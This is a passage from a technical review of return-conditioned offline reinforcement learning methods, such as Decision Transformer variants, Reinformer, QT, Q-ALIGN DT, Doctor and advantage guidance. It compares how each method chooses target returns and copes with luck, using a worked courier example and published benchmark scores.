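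The penalty must also be limited to the trajectories with the highest returns. When Nguyen and colleagues extended it to the top half of the data, or to all of it, the model performed poorly on Walker2d's medium-replay data. It was then learning to imitate bad trajectories when given very high targets. Making the penalty ten times stronger also hurt performance.

On the four Atari games, CWBC raised RvS's average from 50.6 to 87.1, still below the Decision Transformer's 97.9. For Qbert and Seaquest, the target was five times the dataset maximum, and the model scored far above that maximum. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty still allows extrapolation. But a model that takes the actions of good trajectories whenever the target is excessive could also beat the best recorded episode by taking those actions more consistently, as in the earlier Seaquest result.

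The penalty made little difference in D4RL's ant mazes. The return there is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so a user has no reason to ask for a return higher than any in the data. Weighting alone raised the average success rate in these mazes from about 18% to 29%.

CWBC makes RvS more robust by keeping its achieved return roughly level as the target rises above the dataset maximum. A user who asks for twice the maximum should get roughly the model's best behaviour, with no indication that the request was out of reach. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not achieve the ideal, in which returns keep rising with the target. They leave open whether or how a model could generalise that far beyond its data.

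## Choosing the target at test time

The user still has to choose a target return when a model copes well with targets that are too high, such as one trained with ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning. The best expected return is unknown without a good policy, so the user has to estimate it from recorded returns, which depend on both skill and luck.

The courier's records illustrate the difficulty. Over 50 days, they contain:

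| Parcels delivered | Days | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | Shortcut |
| 6 | 25 | Main road |
| 8 | 5 | Shortcut |

The courier averaged 4.6 parcels. Targets of 6 and 8 are both within the range of the data, but a target of 8 leads the model to the shortcut, which averages only 3.2.

### Fixed rules and trial runs

The simplest rule is to cap the target at the dataset maximum. Nguyen and colleagues compared four fixed targets for RvS on three Walker2d datasets: 0.8 and 1.0 times the dataset maximum, and 1.0 and 2.0 times the expert return. The dataset maximum worked best on the medium-replay and medium-expert data, but 0.8 times the maximum worked best on the medium data. This may be because few trajectories in the medium data come close to the highest return, so the network has few examples to learn from in that range.

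A cap also prevents any useful extrapolation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If it applies only to the initial target, it does not stop drift. The unmet target in the earlier example drifted even though it started at exactly the dataset maximum. A cap does not address luck either, since it still allows a target of 8 in the courier example.

Trial runs can show when a high return in the data came from luck, because they measure the average return that each target produces. If the courier's employer tried a target of 8 for a few weeks, the average would settle near 3.2. A single day would not be enough, since the shortcut beats the main road one day in five. Trial runs can't help when every available target is poor. In the earlier example where the good action usually gives a return of 1 but the behaviour policy rarely takes it, the best target gives an average of only 0.5.

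The main objection to trial runs is that they require interacting with the environment, which offline learning does not allow. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues did not tune RvS's targets, although Emmons and colleagues had.

### Sampling a high but plausible return

Setting targets by hand becomes impractical when one model has to perform many tasks. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single 200-million-parameter transformer to play 41 Atari games. The training data contained 4.1 billion steps from agents learning each game by trial and error, from their first attempts to their last.

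In this model's input sequence, the return-to-go comes after the game image and before the action, so the network can predict the return as well as the action. At each step, it gives a probability to every whole-number return from −20 to 100. (The program first reduces each reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that all the games share one scale.) The program then samples a target $R$ with a log-probability equal, up to a constant, to

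$$\log P(R\mid\text{history})+\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}.$$

The first term keeps the target plausible and the second tilts it towards high returns. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 in every experiment. Because the range covers 120 points, each extra 12 points of return multiplies a target's weight by about 2.7. With three possible returns, the effect is:

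| Return | Predicted probability | Relative weight from the tilt | Probability of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | 1 | 21% |
| 36 | 29% | 7.4 | 63% |
| 60 | 1% | 54.6 | 16% |

A return with a predicted probability of zero cannot become the target. The model then samples an action for the chosen target and repeats the procedure at the next step. It makes a new prediction each time instead of subtracting rewards from the target, so shortfalls do not accumulate.

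Lee and colleagues summarised performance by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the games' scores. Their model reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the training data, and it beat a transformer trained by behaviour cloning on 31 of the 41 games. In a test with smaller models, it also did better when trained on all the data than on only the top 10% of episodes. Models that specialised in a single game still performed best. Each result comes from one training run, and a comparison with behaviour cloning does not show how tilted sampling compares with a well-chosen fixed target.

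The tilt depends only on the size of a return, so it favours lucky returns as much as earned ones. Suppose the courier's employer uses tilted sampling with $\kappa=10$ and a range of 2 to 8 parcels. The target is then 8 on about 85% of days, and the average return falls to 3.6, below the courier's own average of 4.6. With the Atari range of −20 to 100, the same $\kappa$ tilts the sampling much less, and the average return rises slightly to 4.7.

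In a one-step task like this one, the procedure gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\beta(a)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\kappa R}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right)\Big|\,a\right].$$

This is the same exponential average that made Levine's uncorrected inference too optimistic about risky actions. As the tilt gets stronger, the result moves from near the ordinary average toward the best outcome.

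### Using each game's own records

Using the same return range for all 41 games causes another problem, because in many of them no recorded episode comes near a return of 100. Suppose every recorded return in a game is 20, but the network mistakenly gives a return of 100 a probability of 0.1%. The tilt multiplies the weight of 100 by nearly 800 relative to that of 20, so the program would choose 100 as its target about 44% of the time.

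In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) plotted the target distributions for two games and found that the original method could select targets between 60 and 100 that were absent from the data. Their method, MTRO, makes two changes to target selection and leaves the trained network as it is.

The first change replaces the exponential tilt with a count from each game's records. The weight of a return is the share of episodes with that return that came from an expert:

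$$P(\text{expert}\mid R)\propto\frac{n_{\text{expert}}(R)}{N(R)}.$$

Tatematsu and Wachi count the last 10% of the episodes in an agent's training as expert.

The other change corrects the network's predicted returns. Over the first 20 steps of an episode, the program measures how far the average prediction is from the distribution of returns in the data, using the KL divergence. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus that divergence, and from then on replaces $\log P(R\mid\text{history})$ with

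$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log P(R\mid\text{history})+\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\log P_{\text{data}}(R).$$

A divergence of 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a divergence of 1 gives the prediction and the data equal weight. The published pseudocode uses the distribution of whole-episode returns as $P_{\text{data}}$ throughout the episode. Late in an episode, the return-to-go should usually be lower than a whole-episode return, so the correction may sometimes push the target too high.

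Tatematsu and Wachi tested MTRO with the published multi-game model on 39 games, playing 50 episodes of each. A score of 1 is human performance:

| Way of choosing targets | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Original tilted sampling | 1.35 |
| Corrected predictions only | 1.37 |
| Expert shares only | 1.61 |
| Both changes (MTRO) | 1.73 |

Scores rose by more than 10% on 14 games and fell by more than 10% on four. Some of these changes are uncertain. On Atlantis, for example, the average rose from 3.9 to 14.8, but the standard deviation between episodes was 19.7. The network was the same throughout, so the overall gain of 28% came from better targets alone.

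MTRO has some protection against luck because it labels episodes as expert by when they took place, not by their return. Suppose the last five of the courier's 50 days count as expert, and on those days the courier took the main road four times and the shortcut once, with a lucky 8 parcels. Then 1 of the 5 days with a return of 8 is expert (20%), compared with 4 of the 25 days with a return of 6 (16%). But a return of 6 is five times as common, so if the predictions match the data, the target is 6 on 80% of days and 8 on 20%. The average return is 5.4, compared with 3.2 for the cap.

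When MTRO's predictions are accurate, its targets generally follow the distribution of returns in the expert episodes. Lucky returns then appear among the targets about as often as they did for the expert, rather than more often. Luck still affects the choice of action, because the model learned what to do for each target from all the data, including the novice episodes. Tatematsu and Wachi also acknowledge that some datasets may contain no expert episodes, and that defining the last 10% as expert is debatable.

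### Predicting the highest return

A different approach is to train the network to predict the highest return that the data support. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinformer*, do this with an expectile, the lopsided average that IQL also uses. For a recorded return-to-go $g$ and a prediction $\hat g$, the loss is

$$\left|\,m-\mathbb{1}(g<\hat g)\,\right|\,(g-\hat g)^2.$$

The squared error has weight $m$ if the prediction is too low and $1-m$ if it is too high. With $m=0.5$, the best prediction is the ordinary average. With $m=0.99$, an underestimate costs 99 times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up:

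| $m$ | Returns of 0, 10 and 50, equally common | Return of 10 in 99% of cases and 50 in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 41.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 49.1 | 30.0 |
| 0.999 | 49.9 | 46.4 |

Zhuang and colleagues prove that as $m$ approaches 1, the best prediction approaches but never exceeds the highest return recorded after the given history. How close it gets at a particular $m$ depends on how rare that return is. In the last column, $m=0.99$ gives a target of 30, which no trajectory achieved.

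At test time, Reinformer uses the current state and recent history to predict the highest return, chooses an action for that return, and predicts again in the next state. It does not subtract the rewards it receives from its target, so the target cannot drift through repeated subtraction. Liu and colleagues' R²CSL method also uses a new target at every step, but Reinformer uses one transformer to predict both targets and actions.

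Zhuang and colleagues explain the benefit with a maze where two recorded trajectories cross. One begins at the start but never reaches the goal, so its return is 0. The other begins elsewhere and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. No recorded trajectory from the start has a return of 1, so a fixed target of 1 might send the agent the wrong way, perhaps into a nearby trap. A target of 0 takes the agent to the crossing but doesn't direct it towards the goal from there. Reinformer should predict 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing.

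To test this, they ran the same model with two different initial targets, its own prediction and the dataset maximum. On D4RL's two small ant mazes, where some trajectories run all the way from start to goal, the predicted targets improved the results by 19%. On the two medium mazes, which require stitching, they improved the results by 70%. The scores on the medium mazes were still only 13.2 and 10.6 out of 100, compared with 78.5 and 83.5 for IQL, so better targets solved only a small part of the stitching problem.

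Reinformer did better on other tasks. On the nine walking-robot datasets it averaged 78.8, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 77.0 for IQL and 77.6 for CQL. On three two-dimensional mazes it averaged 63.4, compared with 46.2 for IQL. However, its score on the medium maze had a standard deviation of 31 over five training runs.

Performance generally improved as $m$ rose, but it sometimes fell at $m = 0.999$. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitting to a few extremely high returns. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the same setting made the predicted returns too high, although this did no visible harm. Predictions can also stay too high after a failure. When a robot completed only half of a kitchen task, the predicted return-to-go never fell to zero, even though the robot earned no more reward.

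Zhuang and colleagues argue that predicted targets avoid requests outside the data, but luck can still distort these targets. For the courier, $m=0.99$ gives a target of 7.7, which is closest to the return on lucky days on the shortcut. With $m=0.9$ the target is 6.1, which is almost exactly right, but only because the lucky days happen to be as rare as they are. Unlike IQL, which averages out chance events first, Reinformer applies the expectile directly to recorded returns, where luck and skill are already mixed.

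### Forgetting a bad start

Reinformer's maze example omits one difficulty. When the agent reaches the crossing from the start, its recent history matches only the trajectory that failed, so a network that relies on this history may keep predicting a return of 0. The earlier *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses this by changing how much history the model uses.

Suppose trajectories A and B pass through the same state, after which A earns 10 and B earns 2. If the agent arrived by B's route, the highest return that matches its full history is 2, but the highest return that matches the current state alone is 10, so the Elastic Decision Transformer (EDT) drops the earlier steps. If the agent arrived by A's route, the full history and the current state alone both give 10, so EDT can keep the full history, which helps it follow A consistently.

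EDT tries every second history length up to a limit, estimates the highest return for each using an expectile with a weight of 0.99, and keeps the length with the highest estimate. It then samples a target with the exponential tilt that Lee and colleagues introduced, rather than using that estimate as the target. Wu and colleagues explain that the expectile is a conservative estimate of the maximum, and that the tilt led to better actions in their tests.

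"Elastic Decision Transformer" (EDT) compared variable and fixed histories on eight datasets, the medium and medium-replay data for the three walking robots and a four-legged one. EDT averaged 71.3 with a variable history, 63.5 with a fixed history of 20 steps and 60.5 with 5 steps. The benefit came mostly on the medium-replay data, which is varied. On Hopper, for example, the variable history raised the score from 67.6 to 89.0 on medium-replay but made no difference on medium.

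EDT's advantage over the ordinary Decision Transformer is less certain. On the six walking-robot datasets, Wu and colleagues reported averages of 63.4 for EDT, 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL. In Zhuang and colleagues' comparison, the Decision Transformer's scores on the same datasets average 61.7, which would leave EDT less than 2 points ahead. Zhuang and colleagues also ran EDT on the two medium ant mazes, where it scored 0.

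Choosing the history with the highest estimate can add to the problem of luck. A short history matches every trajectory that a longer one does, and usually others too, so shortening the history can never lower the true maximum. EDT selects a longer history only when the two tie, or when the longer one makes the high return common enough to raise the expectile. Suppose a driver passes a sign that warns of a closed lane ahead. The full history points to a slow trip, but the current view of the road also matches trips on days when the lane was open. EDT would tend to drop the sign from the history and set the time of a fast trip as its target.

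### Correcting the target during an episode

The methods above either fix the target at the start or choose a new one at every step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DaCe-DT*, keep the usual subtraction of rewards but correct the target when it becomes unrealistic. Their model learns many robot-arm tasks at once, using short demonstrations to identify the task. A separate network $V$ estimates the achievable return from the demonstration and the history so far. Its first estimate sets the initial target. After each reward, the program compares the remaining target with a new estimate:

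$$\hat R_t=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } |R_t^{\text{raw}}-V|>\varepsilon,\\ R_t^{\text{raw}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_t^{\text{raw}}$ is the previous target minus the last reward, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. In the earlier drift example, the remaining target was 750 halfway through the episode, when the best recorded return-to-go was 500. If $V$ were 500 and $\varepsilon$ were 100, the program would lower the target to 500. The program can also raise the target when the agent reaches a state with better prospects, which is meant to help with stitching.

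Wang and colleagues tested DaCe-DT on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded in 88.4% of attempts with near-optimal data and 64.0% with weaker data, compared with 78.8% and 57.5% for the best earlier offline methods. These gains are not all due to the target, because DaCe-DT also changes how it selects demonstrations and how much of each one it uses. On a set of 30 tasks, the success rates were:

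| Addition to the basic model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Target correction only | 82.6% |
| Adaptive demonstration length only | 83.7% |
| Retrieval of relevant demonstrations only | 85.3% |
| All three | 93.3% |

The target correction helped considerably by itself, but slightly less than either of the other additions. It also relies on frequent rewards, so Wang and colleagues switched it off for a set of mazes that give a reward only at the goal.

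The correction stops drift but does not remove luck from the estimate. Wang and colleagues train $V$ with an expectile loss on the difference

$$r+\gamma V(\text{next history})-V(\text{current history}).$$

This difference includes the effect of chance on the reward and the next state. If the only available action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, a weight of 0.9 produces a value of 9, although the average is 5.

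DaCe-DT learns a separate expectile weight $\tau$ for each task. Wang and colleagues expect noisy tasks to settle on cautious weights near 0.5, but their loss does not guarantee this. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 0, the lowest possible loss for a given weight is $50\,\tau(1-\tau)$, which is 12.5 at a weight of 0.5 but approaches zero as the weight approaches 1. Training the value and the weight together would therefore push the weight towards 1, the most optimistic setting, and the value towards 10. DaCe-DT also retrieves demonstrations only from trajectories whose return is at least as high as the current target, so if luck has inflated that target, the model may receive demonstrations only from the luckiest trajectories.

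## Using learned values to keep requests realistic

A lucky day on the courier's shortcut has a return label of 8, although the shortcut brings only 3.2 parcels on average. Several methods keep the target return, or something like it, as a model input and add a value function that estimates this average. The request then depends less on how lucky the recorded trajectories were, but the value function's errors carry over to the model.

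### Matching the average return during training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a second network called the critic. It predicts the return that follows an action as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The policy then learns by minimising

$$\lVert a_t-\hat a_t\rVert^2+\alpha\,\ell\!\left(\frac{R_t-\mu(\hat a_t)}{\sigma(\hat a_t)}\right),$$

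where $R_t$ is the recorded return-to-go and $\ell$ is a squared error that can penalise a shortfall more than an excess. The left-hand term is ordinary imitation. The other term favours actions whose average return is close to the label, and its weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from zero during training.

In the earlier case that no target could fix, with a 10% chance of an unusual payoff, the good action returns 1 in 90% of episodes and the bad action does so in 10%. Both have a standard deviation of 0.3. For a target of 1, the good action's average is a third of a standard deviation below the target, and the bad action's is three standard deviations below. In tests of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that the critic brought the model close to the best possible average, while the ordinary Decision Transformer stayed well below it.

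Dividing by $\sigma$ can cause trouble when one action is riskier than the other. In the earlier choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a certain 10, the gamble's average return is 99 below a target of 100 and the certain return is 90 below it, which slightly favours the certain 10. But the gamble's standard deviation is about 10, so dividing by it reduces the shortfall to about 10. The certain option's standard deviation is close to zero, so its scaled shortfall is enormous. The critic term in the published formula would therefore favour the gamble. This problem could not appear in the tests because their two actions always had equal standard deviations.

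On the nine walking-robot datasets, the critic raised the Decision Transformer's average score from 77.7 to 82.4. Hopper's medium data accounted for more than two thirds of the gain. When the researchers withheld all rewards until the end of the episode, the average gain fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. They also chose the target and history length for each dataset by running the models in the environment, which a strictly offline user could not do.

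The critic learns from the returns that the behaviour policy collected, which limits how much it can help with stitching. In the earlier two-step example, where each recorded trajectory earns 1 and the best possible return is 2, the critic would estimate an average return of 1 for each first action.

### Pushing towards the highest value

The Q-value regularised transformer, or QT, learns a Q-function that can combine parts of different trajectories. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with the loss

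$$\text{imitation error}-\alpha\,Q(s,\hat a),$$

which rewards the model for choosing actions with high estimated values. At test time, the program tries several target returns at once. It generates an action for each target, carries out the action with the highest $Q$, and subtracts the reward from all the targets.

For the courier, a target of 6 would produce the main road and a target of 8 would produce the shortcut. With accurate values of 6 for the main road and 3.2 for the shortcut, the program would choose the main road. The user doesn't need to know which target is right, as long as one of them leads to a good action.

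Hu and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Tasks | Decision Transformer | CQL | QT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking-robot datasets | 76.2 | 80.6 | 89.8 |
| Three two-dimensional mazes | 13.8 | 62.0 | 172.5 |
| Six walking-robot datasets, rewards withheld until the end | 50.8 | 7.2 | 68.6 |

On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the same transformer scored 79.4 without a Q-function. Using the Q-function only to choose among actions at test time raised the score to 87.6, and using it only in the training loss raised the score to 97.7. Doing both gave 98.5, so most of the improvement came from the training loss.

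That loss also makes QT insensitive to its target. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Yang and Zhang measured an alignment error of 63.7 for QT. A model that earned QT's best score of 112.6 for every target from 0 to 100 would have an error of about 69, so QT barely followed low targets.

### Keeping actions in the right order

Q-ALIGN DT, the method that Yang and Zhang proposed, uses values to rank the model's responses to different targets. Its constraint is that raising the target $g$ must not lower the estimated value of the chosen action:

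$$\frac{\partial Q(s,\pi(s,g))}{\partial g}\ge 0.$$

In training, the program shifts all the returns-to-go in the input by the same random amount and compares the learned values of the model's actions before and after the shift. If the value moves in the opposite direction to the returns-to-go, the penalty is the size of the change in value. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.

Suppose the model's action for a target of 2,000 has an estimated value of 1,900. If raising the target to 2,500 lowers the value to 1,800, the penalty is 100. If the value instead rises to 1,950, there is no penalty, even though it rose by only 50 while the target rose by 500. Yang and Zhang chose this one-sided rule because a Q-function learned from fixed data often gets the scale of returns wrong, and they did not want the policy to exploit those errors. A model whose actions did not depend on the target would also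 avoid the penalty, so the imitation loss is still needed to train the model to match its actions to each target.

The Q-function and the policy train together. To estimate the value of the next state, the algorithm conditions the policy on the recorded return-to-go plus a fixed amount. If this amount is zero, the Q-function mostly evaluates the behaviour policy. A large amount moves its estimates towards the value of the best recorded actions, much as a higher expectile does in IQL.

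Yang and Zhang's main claim about high targets is that, as the target grows without limit, the model's action approaches

$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a),$$

the action with the highest value. If this held with accurate values, asking for too much would be harmless. In the gambling environment, a request for 500 would produce the safe action.

The theorem assumes a fixed Q-function and a dataset that covers every possible action. Robot recordings cover only a small part of the possible torques, so the action with the highest estimated value may be one that nobody tried. The ordering constraint alone also doesn't prove the claim, because a model whose actions stopped improving at a mediocre level would satisfy it. Under a companion theorem, the Q-function converges to the best values achievable with recorded actions if the increase during training is large enough. In practice, Yang and Zhang kept the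 increase moderate because large increases can make training unstable.

On the nine walking-robot datasets, Q-ALIGN DT averaged 95.2, against 89.8 for QT and 76.5 for IQL. Its average alignment error was 9.0, less than half the Decision Transformer's. On the HalfCheetah medium dataset, it scored 65.3 with an alignment error of 12.4. A model that followed the target perfectly up to 65.3 and then levelled off would have an error of 11.8, so Q-ALIGN DT came close to the robust behaviour that earlier models lacked.

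Part of the improved alignment comes from an extra convolution layer, which combines neighbouring tokens before the attention layers. Without it, the error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 14.2, though the best scores hardly changed. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which has no Q-function, still followed targets more closely on two of the three Hopper datasets.

In a harder test of control, Yang and Zhang took a model trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and used only the target return to make the robot run at specified speeds. The model's return on this new task was −142.3 (higher is better), compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer and −121.6 for MACAW, a method trained on the speed task itself.

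### Checking candidate actions before using them

Pei and colleagues' Doctor method checks the model's actions at test time. It samples several targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and estimates each action's value. It then carries out the action whose estimated value is closest to the original target.

For example, a user asks for 1,000 and the program samples five targets between 900 and 1,100:

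| Sampled target | Estimated value of the resulting action | Distance from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 920 | 850 | 150 |
| 960 | 980 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 110 |
| 1,040 | 1,030 | 30 |
| 1,080 | 1,120 | 120 |

Doctor uses the action generated for 960. An ordinary return-conditioned model would use the one generated for 1,000, which has an estimated value of 890. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value, as QT does, would select the one valued at 1,120. If the user asked for 2,000 and the candidates had the same five values, Doctor would also choose that action, since its value is the closest to 2,000.

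Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's true value differs from the request by at most

$$\rho+2\varepsilon.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between the request and the true value of the best-matching candidate, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. The error counts twice because the best match can seem further from the request than it is, while another candidate seems closer. If the estimates are off by up to 50, Doctor's choice can be up to 100 further from the request than the best candidate. Under certain assumptions, generating more candidates shrinks $\rho$ but not $\varepsilon$. The bound applies only to a single decision, and the errors can accumulate over an episode.

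Luck can still mislead Doctor in two ways. First, only the large gamble ever returned 5 in the gambling environment, so a user who asks for 5 and samples targets between 4 and 6 will probably get that gamble as every candidate. Doctor would then have no other action to choose, even if it accurately valued the gamble at −5. Second, the values can be too optimistic, because Doctor learns them with an expectile that does not first average over chance events. With a weight of 0.9, the large gamble's value would be 3, higher than the safe action's value of 1.

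To test high targets, Pei and colleagues removed the trajectories with the highest returns from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. Doctor's achieved returns followed the targets more closely than those of the Decision Transformer or a masked-trajectory model called MTM. When the target was above every remaining return, Doctor tended to choose high-value actions. In a separate test on Hopper with the best 10% of the data removed, achieved returns matched the targets more closely as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 300. With two candidates, Doctor behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned model.

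On the full medium datasets, checking the candidates reduced the average gap between target and achieved return from 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker2d and from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the gap fell only from 12.9 to 10.4. The check added little computing time because the program evaluates all the candidates together. When asked for high returns, Doctor averaged 85.5 on the usual nine datasets, compared with 79.8 for IQL and 75.2 for the Decision Transformer.

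Low targets can still be hard to match. In a small maze, Doctor achieved a return of 80.2 when asked for 80, but 37.8 when asked for 10.

### Asking for a better action instead of a return

A user can avoid choosing a return altogether by asking for an action that is better than usual. The advantage of an action is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

its expected return minus the average expected return from that state. The courier averages 4.6 parcels, so the main road has an advantage of 1.4 and the shortcut −1.4. The shortcut keeps this label even on the lucky days when it brings 8 parcels. There is also no running total to subtract rewards from, so an unmet request does not grow during the episode.

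Gao, Wu and colleagues used this idea in the Advantage-Conditioned Transformer, described in *ACT* (2024). They learn value functions, label each recorded action with its estimated advantage, and train a transformer to predict actions from these labels. They also train another network to predict a value close to the highest advantage recorded in each state, and use its prediction as the request at test time. The request can therefore be large where the choice of action matters and close to zero elsewhere.

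This method can use broken trajectories, for which the return-to-go is unknown. Gao and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer performed much worse when they cut its training trajectories into pieces. Requesting a high advantage also has a stronger theoretical basis than requesting a high return-to-go. If every action has a positive true advantage over some policy, following those actions earns more on average than that policy does, whereas a high return-to-go doesn't guarantee such an improvement.

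This argument only works if the label averages out luck. Gao and colleagues' second method for estimating advantages uses the rewards actually received over many steps, which helps when rewards are rare. At its most extreme setting, the estimate is the recorded return minus the state's value. For choosing between actions in the same state, this is equivalent to the original return label, so it still includes luck.

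### Good-or-bad labels for robots

Recent robot policies reduce the advantage to a single good-or-bad label. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence system that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. A value function estimates how many steps remain until the robot completes its task. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as such, and users ask it for good ones.

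Suppose the value function estimates that 40 steps remain, and ten steps later it estimates 25. The robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so the advantage is 5 and the label is likely to be "good". An exceptional action gets the same label as a good one, but every request is one the model has seen many times in training, so a user cannot ask for an advantage far beyond the data.

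Amin and colleagues trained the value function on the outcomes of complete episodes. They acknowledge that a Q-function that learns from other policies' data could in principle do better, but found their approach simple and highly reliable. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the robots' rate of task completion and roughly halved their failure rate. But the robots also collected new data between training rounds, and people sometimes corrected their mistakes, so the results do not show how much the labels would help in strictly offline learning.

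### When a high advantage is also out of range

A requested numerical advantage can be too high, just as a requested return can. If the best recorded action in a state has an advantage of 3, a request for 10 requires the model to extrapolate. Zhou and Levine (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* that requesting a moderate advantage discourages actions with higher advantages.

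In experiments, ordinary advantage-conditioned models also often ignored the requested advantage. Across 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, changing the request from the 10th to the 90th percentile affected the model's actions less than half as much as changing its random starting noise. Asking for different advantages made practically no difference to performance. Replacing the network with a transformer did not solve the problem.

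Advantage Guidance compares the model's responses to two ordinary requests, one for a high advantage $y_+$ and one for a lower advantage $y_-$. The model generates an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step. At each step, the method subtracts the adjustment for $y_-$ from the adjustment for $y_+$, multiplies the difference by a weight $w$, and adds the result to the adjustment that plain imitation would make.

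The mathematics is simple if the label equals the true advantage plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,y_+)}{\pi(a\mid s,y_-)}=\frac{y_+-y_-}{\sigma_y^2}\,A(s,a)+\text{constant}.$$

The comparison therefore favours every increase in advantage, with no penalty for exceeding $y_+$. Ideally, the resulting policy is proportional to the behaviour policy multiplied by

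$$\exp\!\left(w\,\frac{y_+-y_-}{\sigma_y^2}\,A(s,a)\right).$$

With three equally common actions, a noise variance of 1 and a weight of 1, the probabilities are:

| Advantage of the action | Behaviour policy | Asking for an advantage of 1 | Comparing requests for 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 1 | 33% | 79% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 87% |

The comparison mostly chooses the best action without requesting an advantage above 1.

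To make the model respond to the label, Zhou and Levine train one network for plain imitation and another for the correction that depends on the advantage. They also sample extra actions in each recorded state and label them with the learned values. This teaches the model which actions go with different advantages in the same state, but it relies on value estimates for unrecorded actions.

Advantage Guidance outperformed the main competing methods overall on 26 tasks with rare rewards, and all the methods used the same value functions. Comparing two requests mattered most on the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations. When the researchers instead asked the trained model directly for large advantages, performance on those tasks dropped sharply, as it does when a model is asked for excessive returns. On the other 20 tasks, the direct request did about as well once the researchers had tuned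 it. Users still have to choose the weight $w$, and Zhou and Levine report that setting it too high usually lowers performance.

### The cost of learning values

Adding a Q-function brings back the estimation errors that return conditioning was meant to avoid, even if the policy still learns by imitation.

Choosing the highest estimate makes the errors worse. Suppose ten candidate actions are all worth 100, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 115, which is 15 more than any of the actions is worth. QT chooses this way at every step, and Doctor does so whenever the target is above all the candidates' estimates. An excessive target can then lead the model to choose the action with the largest overestimate instead of the best action.

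To reduce these errors, Wang and colleagues stop training the critic when its error on held-out data suggests overfitting, and all the transformer methods keep some form of imitation. Q-ALIGN DT needed a different way of training its Q-function for the ant mazes, where rewards are rare. Yang and Zhang leave a more robust version for such tasks to future work.

Rare rewards can cause value learning to fail, but published results differ on how badly. On six walking-robot datasets with rewards withheld until the end of each episode, CQL averaged 7.2 in Hu and colleagues' comparison and 46.5 in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025). On Hopper's medium-replay data, the two scores were 7.7 and 83.1. A single poor CQL result is therefore weak evidence against value-based learning in general.

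### When return conditioning is still worth choosing

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested three methods on four datasets from a four-legged robot. With dense rewards, the robot received its usual reward at every step. With sparse rewards, a trajectory earned 1 if its original return was in the top quarter of the dataset and 0 otherwise. Averaging their scores over the four datasets gives:

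| Method | Dense rewards | Sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| CQL | 105.4 | 96.9 |
| IQL | 110.6 | 83.3 |

The value-based methods did better with dense rewards, while the Decision Transformer had a small lead with sparse ones. Caunhye and Jeewa conclude that the Decision Transformer is less sensitive to how often rewards arrive. But its average score is steady partly because large changes on individual datasets offset each other. Switching from dense to sparse rewards lowered its score from 88.1 to 66.3 on the medium-replay data and raised it from 90.2 to 120.6 on the medium-expert data. The sparse label may have helped there by clearly separating the best expert trajectories from the rest.

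If that is the reason, discarding the worse trajectories should work just as well. Omori and colleagues tested this by cloning only the top 10% of trajectories in the nine walking-robot datasets, again with rewards withheld until the end. This method averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. On two robot-arm tasks with a reward only for success, cloning the successful trajectories worked in 89% of attempts, compared with 86% for the Decision Transformer and 30% for CQL. Cloning also used about half as many parameters and trained about three times faster.

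Omori and colleagues argue that, when an episode either succeeds or fails, the return label only marks which trajectories are good. But their results do not show that the failures are useless. Training the Decision Transformer on only the top 10% of the walking-robot data lowered its average to 72.9, so it seems to have learned something from the other trajectories. Those trajectories may matter more when there are very few successes to clone.

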